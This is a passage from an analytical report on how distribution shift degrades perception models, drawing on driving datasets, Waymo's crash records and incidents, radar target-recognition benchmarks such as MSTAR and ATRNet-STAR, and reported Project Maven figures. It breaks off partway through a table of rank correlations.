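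Bad weather also makes labelling harder, because it hides parts of the scene. The ACDC annotators therefore used a second image of the same place in normal conditions, which helped them label even the parts they couldn't make out in the original image. This presumably works better for roads and buildings than for cars, which may have moved between the two images.

A military tester could use the same idea by flying a drone along one route in clear air and again in haze. Because the terrain would be the same, she could attribute most of any drop in score to the weather. To find out how much of the drop better training could recover, she would still need to score a second model trained on hazy images, as in the WILDS comparisons.

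### A night test that showed no loss

Models don't always become less accurate outside daytime. Koh and colleagues considered BDD100K for WILDS and trained a model on 64,993 BDD100K images, roughly half of them from daytime. The model had to decide which of nine kinds of object, such as buses, pedestrians and traffic lights, each image contained. It was right 87.1 per cent of the time on a mixture of day and other images, and 89.7 per cent on a set with no daytime images. Earlier researchers had found that detection and segmentation got worse outside daytime.

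The team attributes this result to the task. At night, a pair of tail lights is enough to show that a car is present, but drawing an accurate box around the car requires seeing its outline, which may be invisible. The scoring may also have raised the night results. "Absent" is usually the right answer for rare objects, and if night images show fewer kinds of object, a model that often answers "absent" will do better on them.

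The training mix matters as much. About half the training images came from outside daytime, so the model had already trained on night images and only their share changed in the test. The experiment doesn't show how a model trained only on daytime images would have performed. The two scores also imply that this model was less accurate on daytime images than on night ones. If half of the mixed set was daytime, and the model was equally accurate on the night images in both sets, its daytime accuracy was about 84.5 per cent.

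Moving the same task from New York to California lowered the score by one point, from 87.9 to 86.9 per cent. Koh and colleagues concluded that harder tasks would be better tests of shift in driving. A good night score for detecting whether a vehicle is in the frame is weak evidence that the system can give the vehicle's position, so a buyer should test the output that her unit will use.

### Car detectors that moved between countries

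In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) studied one of these harder tasks, in which a detector draws a 3D box around each car using LiDAR data. LiDAR uses a laser scanner to record the surroundings as a cloud of 3D points. The team trained and tested detectors on five datasets: KITTI from around Karlsruhe in Germany, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse, Lyft and Waymo from American cities.

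A detection counted as correct if the predicted box overlapped the true one closely enough:

IoU = volume inside both boxes / volume inside at least one of them > 0.7

Average precision combines missed cars and false alarms into a score from 0 to 100. For unobstructed cars within 30 metres, a detector trained on the KITTI dataset scored 82.5 on KITTI but 11.9 on Waymo's data. A detector trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3 on that data but 13.1 on KITTI. The shift gap, which is the difference between the two detectors' scores on the same dataset, was 73.4 points on Waymo's data and 69.4 points on KITTI.

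WILDS could not make this test-to-test comparison fairly. It isn't perfectly fair here either, because the Waymo training set had 12,000 scenes and KITTI's had 3,712. But the detector trained on the smaller set did far better in Germany, so a shortage of data can't explain the Waymo-trained detector's loss of accuracy there.

The datasets differed in many ways, including their scanners, weather and streets. To find out which differences mattered, Wang and colleagues first relaxed the required overlap (IoU) between predicted and true boxes. On KITTI, scores rose immediately, and below an IoU of about 0.4 the detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the local one, because they had been finding the cars but drawing the boxes inaccurately.

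The team then kept the position and direction of each predicted box but replaced its size with the true size. The KITTI detector's score on Waymo's data rose from 11.9 to 77.1, and the Waymo detector's score on KITTI rose from 13.1 to 78.2. The detectors had learned the size of cars in their training data and kept drawing boxes of roughly that size. The team points out that the best-selling vehicle in the US was a pickup truck about 5 metres long, while Germany's was a compact car of about 4 metres.

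An invented example shows why modest errors in size lowered scores so much. Suppose a vehicle is 5 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, and the detector draws a box of 4 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres in the right place. The smaller box lies inside the larger one, so the IoU is 10.8/18 = 0.60, and the detection counts as a miss. Seen from above, without the height, the overlap is 7.2/10 = 0.72, and the detection counts as correct. The real results fit this pattern, since the KITTI detector scored 45.2 on Waymo's data when the boxes were compared from above.

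Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first adds the average difference in car size to every predicted box. The second resizes the cars in the original training data, both the boxes and the laser points inside them, and trains the detector further on the altered scenes. This method needs the average car size in the new country but no labelled scenes from there. The third trains the detector further on ten labelled local scenes. The scores below are for the same nearby cars.

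| Trained on → tested on | No correction | Resized predictions | Resized training cars | Ten local scenes | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Argoverse | 27.7 | 9.0 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 13.3 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| KITTI → Waymo | 11.9 | 16.2 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| Argoverse → KITTI | 33.9 | 5.7 | 46.1 | 49.7 | 82.5 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 13.4 | 31.5 | 35.6 | 58.7 | 82.5 |
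| Waymo → KITTI | 13.1 | 3.9 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 82.5 |

Resizing the training cars closed just over half of the gap between KITTI and Waymo in both directions, but only a quarter of the gap from Argoverse to KITTI. Resizing the predictions often made the results worse, because the detectors already adjusted their boxes a little when the laser points showed a smaller or larger car, so the full correction overshot. Wang and colleagues describe car size as the dominant cause of the loss, which seems right for KITTI and Waymo but too strong for some of the other pairs.

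A larger gap remained for distant cars. For cars 50 to 70 metres away, resizing the training cars raised the KITTI detector's score on Waymo's data from 12.0 to 25.1, against 41.1 for the local detector. Sensor quality also mattered. The nuScenes scanner is the weakest of the five, and its data have about a tenth as many laser points per car as Waymo's. Yet when the team scored boxes from above, the nuScenes detector did better on Lyft's data (89.0) than on nuScenes data (73.4). The team suggests that good sensors matter more in use than in training. If so, an armed force's old data may still be useful after it upgrades a sensor.

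These results support diagnosing a shift before trying general robustness training. Koh and colleagues tested three general algorithms that mostly failed to help with new domains, but they used other tasks, so the comparison is loose. Here, two simple checks identified a specific error, and using a table of average car sizes removed much of it. The checks may also show that no remedy is needed. If a unit only has to know that a vehicle is present and roughly where it is, a box that is half a metre too short may not matter.

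But using ten labelled scenes did better than resizing in five of the six rows, and it required no diagnosis. With 20 scenes, the detectors from Lyft and Waymo matched one trained from scratch on 500 KITTI scenes. Diagnosis is most valuable when a tester can't get local labels, or when the cause is something she can look up, such as a vehicle's dimensions.

### The operational design domain

A developer can also respond to shift by restricting where and when a system works. The operational design domain is the stated conditions, such as roads, weather, speed and light, in which an automated system is meant to work. The industry uses it in classifying automation. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body backed by US insurers. It describes a Level 4 vehicle as one that does all the driving within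 specified conditions, without a human driver. At Level 3, someone in the driver's seat must still take over on request.

A useful specification sets measurable limits, such as "no snowfall, and visibility above 200 metres" rather than "good weather". It also sets limits for combinations of conditions, since a vehicle that handles rain by day and dry roads at night may not handle rain at night. The driving record of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives a rough picture of a real operating domain. Waymo reports that its present cities have no appreciable snowfall and that it has driven only limited miles on freeways. According to Quartz (2026), analysts consider Waymo's safety data limited because the fleet drives only on urban roads that it has mapped beforehand.

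The vehicle also has to recognise when it is about to leave its domain. Some limits are easy to monitor because the measurement doesn't depend on the perception software. Satellite positioning and a map show whether the car is in the permitted area, a clock shows the time, and a weather service can warn of snow. Monitoring other limits depends on the same cameras and models that the new condition may impair. For example, a car can avoid deep water only if it recognises the shiny surface ahead as deep water. General shift detectors are little help with a single image, judging by the high false-alarm rates that Almansour and Tonguz found on aerial scenes.

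Once the vehicle is outside its domain, it needs a fallback, which is a way to keep people safe without continuing to drive normally. It can slow down, pull over, stop where it is or ask a remote assistant for help. The safe choice depends on where the vehicle is. A stopped car is usually harmless at the kerb but can be dangerous in a junction or on a road that is starting to flood.

### Comparing crash rates on matched roads

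Once a fleet is large enough, its crash rate reflects how well the whole system works, including the driving software, the maps, the limits on the fleet's use and the remote staff. It is therefore only indirect evidence about perception, but it measures what the public cares about.

A fair comparison needs the crash rate of human drivers on similar roads. Robotaxis spend much of their time where customers are, often in dense districts where people crash more. Waymo therefore weights the human rate by where its own cars drive:

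human benchmark = Σ w_a r_a

Here w_a is the share of Waymo's miles in area a, and r_a is the crash rate of human-driven vehicles there. The company calculates r_a from police reports and official mileage for the same counties, excluding freeways. It also raises the injury crash count, because about 32 per cent of these crashes go unreported to the police.

Waymo's latest figures run to the end of June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company produced them itself from its mileage records and the crash reports it must file with the federal government. The table gives crashes with any reported injury, regardless of fault.

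| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95 per cent less frequent than in the benchmark. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because even this mileage is too small for a statistically significant result.

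Waymo's own rate varied between cities by a factor of less than two, while the human benchmark varied by a factor of more than three, so the percentages in the last column depend a lot on how people drive and report crashes in each place. Assessing whether the system performed well in a new city also requires looking at its own rate.

Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, the newest city in the table. At the human rate, that distance would have produced about 56 injury crashes. Waymo had about seven, which is strong evidence of a lower rate. The record is too short to give equally strong evidence on serious injuries. The expected number was about 1.9 and Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of also having none.

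Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates and other unsuitable records from the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes, which involved several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 per cent of them to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 64 of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive gives for human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

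The insurers' results varied more between cities. The overall crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent below it in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4 per cent above it in Austin. These figures include crashes without injuries and cover an earlier period, so they don't contradict Waymo's table, but the choice of outcome seems to matter.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that Waymo's cars are compared with an average human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the difference in accidents may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. The study answers much of the criticism about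 old cars but not about distracted drivers, and an insurer carried it out in collaboration with Waymo. Neither Waymo nor Teoh and colleagues could compare driving at the same times of day, because the human mileage data don't record the time.

The record is also limited as evidence about distribution shift, because Waymo chose where and when to expand and kept changing its software. Waymo (2026) stresses that its results stayed consistent as the service added Atlanta and airports, though its totals combine all the software versions. They show that a careful operator can expand to new cities without a rise in crashes, but not that one fixed model works in places that are new to it.

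### Failures in unfamiliar conditions

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's report that combined figures can understate edge cases and embarrassing traffic jams. Several incidents from 2025 and 2026 support his argument.

In December 2025, large power cuts in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) reports that several robotaxis stalled and added to gridlock in parts of the city. Waymo said its cars had all requested confirmation from remote staff at the same time, and the staff could not keep up. Asking for help is a sensible fallback when one car has trouble, but it failed here because the same change affected many cars at once. An armed force that expects one operator to support many drones should test what happens when they all need help at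 the same time.

Floods exposed a fault in Waymo's fallback, which was designed to slow the car at a possibly flooded road but not necessarily to stop it. In April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into standing water in San Antonio, and the water carried it into a creek. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and added restrictions to keep them off roads where flash floods may occur, in effect narrowing the operational design domain. The San Antonio service was still suspended when SFist reported the recall.

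School buses have been a harder problem to fix. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arms. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry in October 2025 after reports that Waymo's cars were driving past such buses. In December the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that schools had recorded 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January, and that those in Austin continued after the recall.

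The regulator has since opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said the update had reached every affected car. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. The inquiry will also examine what caused the incidents after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

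In at least one case, a person was partly at fault. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes federal accident investigators' preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The weather was clear and the road dry. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

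Nobody crashed in that incident, so crash rates don't include it. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so the failure may also be too rare to show up in an ordinary test with a hundred buses. The schools found the pattern because their buses carry cameras.

On 23 January, a child ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. The company told the public that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Reasonable people could still judge the crash differently, because a car can react faster than any person and still have been going too fast for the conditions. Blad reports that NHTSA is also examining how the car is meant to behave in school zones at pick-up and drop-off times.

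### What a military user would have to do without

Waymo could begin each service on a very small scale. Teoh and colleagues report that its annual driverless mileage grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024 in Phoenix, and from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024 in San Francisco. An early mistake could therefore affect only a few people, and engineers had time to correct it. An armed force rarely chooses the place or date of a war, and may have to use a system across a whole theatre in the first week.

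Daily driving then provides steady evidence. The fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week and, at its current crash rate, has two or three injury crashes in that time. If that rate doubled, the company would probably notice within a couple of months. A target detector, by contrast, may go unused for years and then process a few hundred real targets, many of which nobody can check. Exercises can provide some of the missing evidence, but only on terrain and with vehicles that the force already has.

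Waymo can also suspend its service, as it did in San Antonio at the cost of lost fares. Uber and Cruise closed their driverless programmes after one notorious crash each. A commander under attack may have no safer alternative to a faulty system, and an aircraft can't pull over as a car can. Stopping is still possible in some military uses. For example, software that sorts satellite images for an analyst can withhold an answer when an image appears to differ from its training data, and the analyst can do the work by hand.

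Finally, the public record exists because NHTSA has required companies since 2021 to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Infobae counts 797 such reports for Waymo in six months. Outsiders such as schools and police add incidents that the company might not have noticed. A military system's errors may be secret, and the people best placed to report a wrongly identified vehicle may be dead or on the other side.

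Civilian rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes usable mileage data, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's competitors. A military force could easily avoid this gap, so its logs should record how many images a detector processed, and in what conditions, along with the errors that people found.

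## Shift measured on military imagery

Most of the public evidence on military perception models comes from radar datasets that researchers built for experiments and from a few reported figures for Project Maven. This evidence is enough to check whether models lose accuracy and rely on shortcuts on military imagery as they do on X-rays and street scenes.

### Why radar images change with the viewing angle

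A small change in viewing angle can make a radar image of a truck look very different, even though a photograph would change little. At 9.6 GHz, a common frequency for this work, radar waves are about 3 centimetres long, and flat metal is smooth enough at that scale to reflect them like a mirror.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, use a standard model that treats a vehicle as a set of scattering centres, which are the points and edges that return strong echoes. At frequency f and viewing angle φ, the total echo is the sum of theirs:

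E(f, φ) = Σ Eᵢ(f, φ)

For an edge of length L that faces direction φ₀, the strength of the echo is, in simplified form, proportional to

|sin(u)/u|, where u = (2πfL/c) sin(φ − φ₀)

and c is the speed of light. The echo is strongest when the radar faces the edge squarely, and it first falls to zero at u = π. For a 2-metre edge at 9.6 GHz, that happens less than half a degree to either side. Corners reflect over a wider range of angles, but bright points still appear and vanish as the radar moves around the vehicle.

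The image also changes with the depression angle, which is how far below the horizontal the radar looks. A vehicle 2 metres high casts a radar shadow about 7.5 metres long at 15 degrees but only 1.2 metres long at 60. Tall objects seem to lean towards the radar in the image because their tops are closer to it than their bases, so a tree can cover a vehicle beside it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, warn that methods developed for photographs can't always be used on radar images without adaptation.

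### MSTAR and its backgrounds

MSTAR has been the main public test of radar recognition for more than 25 years. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the 1990s. It consists of small images, each centred on one of ten types of military vehicle. In the standard test, a model trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks now score about 99 per cent.

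Harder tests, which researchers call extended operating conditions, use a different viewing angle, target variant, background or sensor setting from training. MSTAR supports only some of these tests, because most of its public images were taken at 15 or 17 degrees and some vehicles are missing at other angles. Even so, *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of studies in the field still relied on MSTAR.

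The 99 per cent is also doubtful as a measure of vehicle recognition. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a modern network called ConvNeXt was trained and tested on MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a border of ground 16 pixels wide. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. With only a square around the vehicle visible, it scored 98.5 per cent. A network can therefore get a high score from the vehicle or a fairly high one from the ground alone, and the ordinary score doesn't show which it is using.

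An earlier experiment by Belloni and others, which Shaya cites, gives more direct evidence of what networks actually use. They took a network trained on whole images and hid parts of the images at test time. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 33 per cent when they removed the background, and to 27 per cent when they hid the vehicle. Blanking out part of an image is itself a shift, which may account for some of the fall, but that network evidently depended on the background.

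*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) traces the problem to the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's. This ratio follows similar patterns in the training and test images, so it can help to identify the class. Changing the ratio at random reduced the influence of the background, but large networks still overfitted to it. Schumacher and others had already warned in 2004 and 2005 that the training and test images share identical ground. The collection details that might explain the link between background and class are not public. Like the pneumonia model that recognised the hospital, a network can score well on MSTAR partly by recognising where the image came from.

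### The design of ATRNet-STAR

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar-equipped drone over 40 types of vehicle in five scenes: city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil. They varied the depression angle, the direction of view around the vehicle (azimuth), the frequency band and the polarisation, which is the orientation of the wave's electric field. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, and uses 97,375 images.

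All 40 vehicle types are civilian and include several small cars of similar size, which may be harder to tell apart than a tank and a truck, so the scores aren't forecasts for military targets. The crew flew mostly at night and never in rain or snow, so the data can't show the effect of weather. Because each image is a small crop around one vehicle, a high score doesn't show that a system can find vehicles in a wide scene.

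Liu and colleagues tested 15 methods in seven settings. Training and test images come from similar conditions in the two matched settings, and one condition changes in each of the other five. Ten of the methods classify vehicles and six detect them; one does both. The classifier columns below give percentage accuracy, and the last column gives the detectors' average precision. HiViT and SARATR-X share an architecture, but SARATR-X was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images.

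| Setting | Training → test | ConvNeXt | HiViT | SARATR-X | Range of ten classifiers | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, 40 types | random split | 96.0 | 86.8 | 96.4 | 76.4–96.4 | 95.5 |
| Matched, 50 types | smaller sample, with MSTAR added | 81.6 | 68.0 | 85.2 | 55.2–85.2 | 79.6 |
| Band | X → Ku (higher frequency) | 88.4 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 60.9–89.2 | 87.5 |
| Polarisation | one → three others | 83.1 | 67.1 | 84.6 | 49.0–84.6 | 75.3 |
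| Depression angle | 15° → 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1 | 31.4 | 39.9 | 21.8–43.1 | 33.5 |
| Azimuth | 0–60° → 60–360° | 21.1 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 14.9–29.0 | 28.7 |
| Scene | sandstone, bare soil → city, factory, woodland | 16.5 | 15.8 | 19.5 | 12.9–33.6 | 37.2 |

Changes of scene and viewing angle lowered scores far more than changes of band or polarisation. The smaller losses may not be due to shift at all. The polarisation setting has 24,361 training images, compared with 68,091 in the 40-type matched setting. In the 50-type setting, which has 18,071 training images and no deliberate shift, ConvNeXt scored 81.6 per cent, slightly below its score under a new polarisation. The ten extra types make this comparison rough, but it suggests a shortage of training data could explain much of the apparent polarisation loss.

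ConvNeXt, trained on views at azimuths from 0 to 60 degrees, scored 36.6 per cent between 300 and 360 degrees but only 10.6 per cent between 240 and 300. Vehicles are roughly symmetrical from left to right, so views from 300 to 360 degrees are close to mirror images of the training views. That would explain the better score, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Pretraining on radar images helped SARATR-X outscore HiViT in every setting, but it reduced the loss from shift only when the sensor changed. Compared with the 40-type matched setting, SARATR-X lost 7.2 points on a new band and HiViT lost 16.1. When the scene changed, SARATR-X lost 76.9 points and HiViT lost 71.0. HDANet, which also learns to outline the vehicle, was the best classifier when the scene changed. It scored 27.6 per cent in woodland, compared with 4.2 for ConvNeXt.

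### How the ground misleads a model in a new scene

Shaya repeated the blanking experiment on ATRNet-STAR to find out how much the background contributes. With the vehicle removed, ConvNeXt scored 63.3 per cent on the random split, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. The table shows the results of training on the two simple scenes and testing on the three others.

| Visible part of the image | Training scenes | New scenes |
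|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, so the network's use of the ground had been causing errors. Accuracy was still very poor, at 30.8 per cent, and may still have depended partly on the ground, because some of it remained visible. The visible square was 80 pixels wide and the median box around a vehicle was 45 by 45 pixels, so about two thirds of a typical square was not vehicle.

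Shift could account for a drop of roughly 65 percentage points in ConvNeXt's score on the city, factory and woodland scenes. The network scored 22.8 per cent on them after training only on sandstone and bare soil. When it trained on a random sample of every scene, it scored 90.8 per cent overall. The three scenes contain about four fifths of all the images, so that result implies at least 88 per cent on them if the random test set has the same mix. The true effect of shift is probably smaller, because the random split puts near-identical views in both the training and test sets and lets the network exploit familiar backgrounds.

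Pretraining on radar made the background shortcut stronger. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X, which was pretrained on radar, was about 6 points more accurate than ConvNeXt on MSTAR and about 4 points more accurate on ATRNet-STAR. The two models had almost the same scores on whole images, so a buyer who compared only those scores would miss the difference. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned to represent terrain texture well during pretraining, but did not test this.

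### Viewing angles missing from the training data

In a separate experiment, Shaya gave every network the same number of training images and varied only the depression angles. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent when it was 30 degrees away and 26 per cent when it was 45 degrees away. Accuracy also varied widely between pairs of angles the same distance apart. Training at 30 degrees gave 71 per cent accuracy on test images at 45 degrees, but training at 45 degrees gave only 41.6 per cent on those at 60 degrees.

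Training on more images taken at 15 degrees did little to improve accuracy at 60 degrees, the largest gap. Liu and colleagues used well over twice as many 15-degree images as Shaya did, but their ConvNeXt scored 21.3 per cent at 60 degrees, against Shaya's 22.4. Adding more distant angles without increasing the total number of images could reduce accuracy, because it left fewer from the most useful angle.

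Accuracy fell further on vehicle types that lacked training images at the test angle when other types had them. An army might face this problem if its image library covered most vehicles at a given angle but lacked a few, perhaps including the newest. Shaya simulated this with 30 vehicle types that had training images at 15 and 60 degrees, and ten that had them only at 15. At 60 degrees, accuracy on those ten types was 9.0 per cent, compared with 22.4 per cent when no type had training images at that angle. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of their images to one of the other 30 types. It seems to have learned to associate the steep angle with those 30 types.

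The network was right on 68.6 per cent of images of the other 30 types, so an average over all 40 would partly hide the failure. Shaya recommends sending an image to an analyst when the nearest library view of a candidate vehicle is too far from the current angle. The system's own angle is usually known, so this check doesn't depend on the network's confidence.

### From simulated radar to real radar

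If a force has no radar images of a vehicle, engineers can simulate them from a 3D computer model. The Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset in 2019 to test how well this works. It pairs about 1,300 measured images of ten vehicle types, partly from MSTAR, with simulated images that have the same viewing angles and sensor settings. But according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), the simulation models the ground as a uniform random rough surface, which differs noticeably from the real ground in speckle (radar's grainy noise) and reflectivity.

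Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks on the simulated images and tested them on measured ones. The team comes mainly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. Without special treatment, the networks scored between 11 and 26 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Models trained on measured MSTAR images score about 99 per cent in the standard test, so the measured images can hardly be too difficult. Nearly all of the loss must come from the difference between simulated and measured images, although models trained on measured images can also use the backgrounds to identify the class.

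Rainey and colleagues then added so much random noise to the simulated training images that they no longer looked much like the originals or real radar images. Accuracy on measured images rose to between 73 and 92 per cent. The noise presumably stopped the networks from relying on individual pixels and the artificial ground. However, the team chose the noise level by its results on measured images, which a force with only simulations couldn't do.

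They trained 50 networks in this way, identical except for their random starting values, and tested them on measured images from a steeper angle of about 30 degrees. Average accuracy was 53.9 per cent, but individual networks scored from 10.5 to 95.6 per cent. The test had only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a good result from one trained network is weak evidence that the next will do well, even with the same code and data.

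The original SAMPLE pairs are also unusually well matched. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested methods that had reached about 90 per cent accuracy on them, but with the vehicles slightly out of alignment and with computer models of two vehicles that didn't match the real ones. The best accuracy fell to 49 per cent. Moving the vehicles around at random during training raised it to 66 per cent. The paper still calls this test very favourable. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) reports that training only on data from another simulator, MOCEM, has reached almost 71 per cent on MSTAR.

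Rainey and colleagues also tested whether a shift detector could indicate when accuracy had fallen. For the four networks they examined closely, the detector marked 48 to 92 per cent of the original simulated images as outliers, but the networks classified 91 to 99 per cent of those images correctly. It marked only 16 to 32 per cent of the measured images, although accuracy on them was lower, at 69 to 87 per cent. This detector's alarms are therefore a poor guide to accuracy, as the aerial-scene experiments also suggested.

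### Simulated weather from a drone

The radar datasets don't cover weather, but *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) simulates it for drone cameras. DARPA and the US Army funded the work. The dataset, MDS-A, shows an artificial city from directly above, and a detector has to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction. The team trained one detector on 1,000 images without weather effects and five others on 1,000 images each, with a different dominant effect for each detector (snow, dust, falling leaves, rain or fog). They then tested all six on three sets of images in which several effects could be strong at once.

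The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of objects found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Training images | Same conditions | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weather effects | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
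| Falling leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Detectors trained on any kind of weather did much better than those trained on none, and on the first two mixed sets the kind hardly mattered. This may be because each weather set also included low levels of the other effects, so five of the detectors were trained on at least a little of every effect. If this carries over to real weather, a force would gain more from adding a few images in each condition than from perfecting its clear-weather set.

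Ngu and colleagues did not train a detector on mixed weather, so their results don't show how much of the performance gap comes from the shift and how much from the images being harder. They also tested rules that discard suspicious detections, such as a pedestrian overlapping a vehicle. For the detector trained without weather, the rules raised precision on the second mixed set from 0.16 to 0.54. The rules can't recover missed objects, and recall, already low, fell from 0.14 to 0.13.

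### The Maven figures and human analysts

The best-known public figures on a fielded system come from Bloomberg's 2024 reporting on Project Maven. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises tests in which analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time. It also reports that the training data were weighted towards deserts. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in good weather and 30 per cent in snow.

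The direction of the result fits the other evidence, but these accounts leave out almost everything a tester would need to interpret it, including the number of images, the sensor, the software version, the false alarm rate, and whether the soldiers and the software examined the same images. With only 20 snow images, for example, the score of 30 per cent would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

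The accounts also give no human score for snow, which would help show whether the images contained enough information, as the radiologists' results did for the Philips mammograms. If soldiers' scores also fell from 84 to about 54 per cent, the snow may simply have hidden the tanks.

Newer figures suggest a similar drop in performance between regions. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty ground. The software also performed poorly with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. This review doesn't describe the test either.

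People don't always do better. In one case in the review, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd in a drone video shortly before a planned strike. When the team later tested Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. But long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre. That makes 1,000 over an area of 10 by 10 kilometres, and if a person needed five seconds to reject each, checking them all would take about 83 minutes.

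In Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* (2024), a US Central Command official named Moore said that people check every step and that errors tend to be obvious. The second claim is plausible for Maven's early tendency to label clouds as flying school buses, but less plausible for a radar classifier that mistakes one vehicle for another, since few people can read radar images unaided.

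### Civilian findings with and without military evidence

The radar data support the civilian findings that a new scene or viewing angle can remove most of a model's accuracy, that models use backgrounds as shortcuts, and that a saturated benchmark can conceal both problems. The evidence is strongest for SAR, where independent researchers have repeated the background experiments. The evidence for optical systems comes from simulated weather and from Maven figures that outsiders cannot check. Changing the sensor reduced accuracy less than changing the scene, but the sensor comparison covered only two radar bands and four polarisations on the same drone.

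The public military evidence seems to include nothing like the experiments in which hundreds of civilian models formed a line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift. The scores that Liu and colleagues published for their ten classifiers allow only a small check. Ranking the classifiers by accuracy in the 40-type matched setting, and again in each shifted setting, gives these rank correlations:

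| Shift | Rank correlation with ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|
| Depression angle | 0.92 |
| Band | 0.92 |
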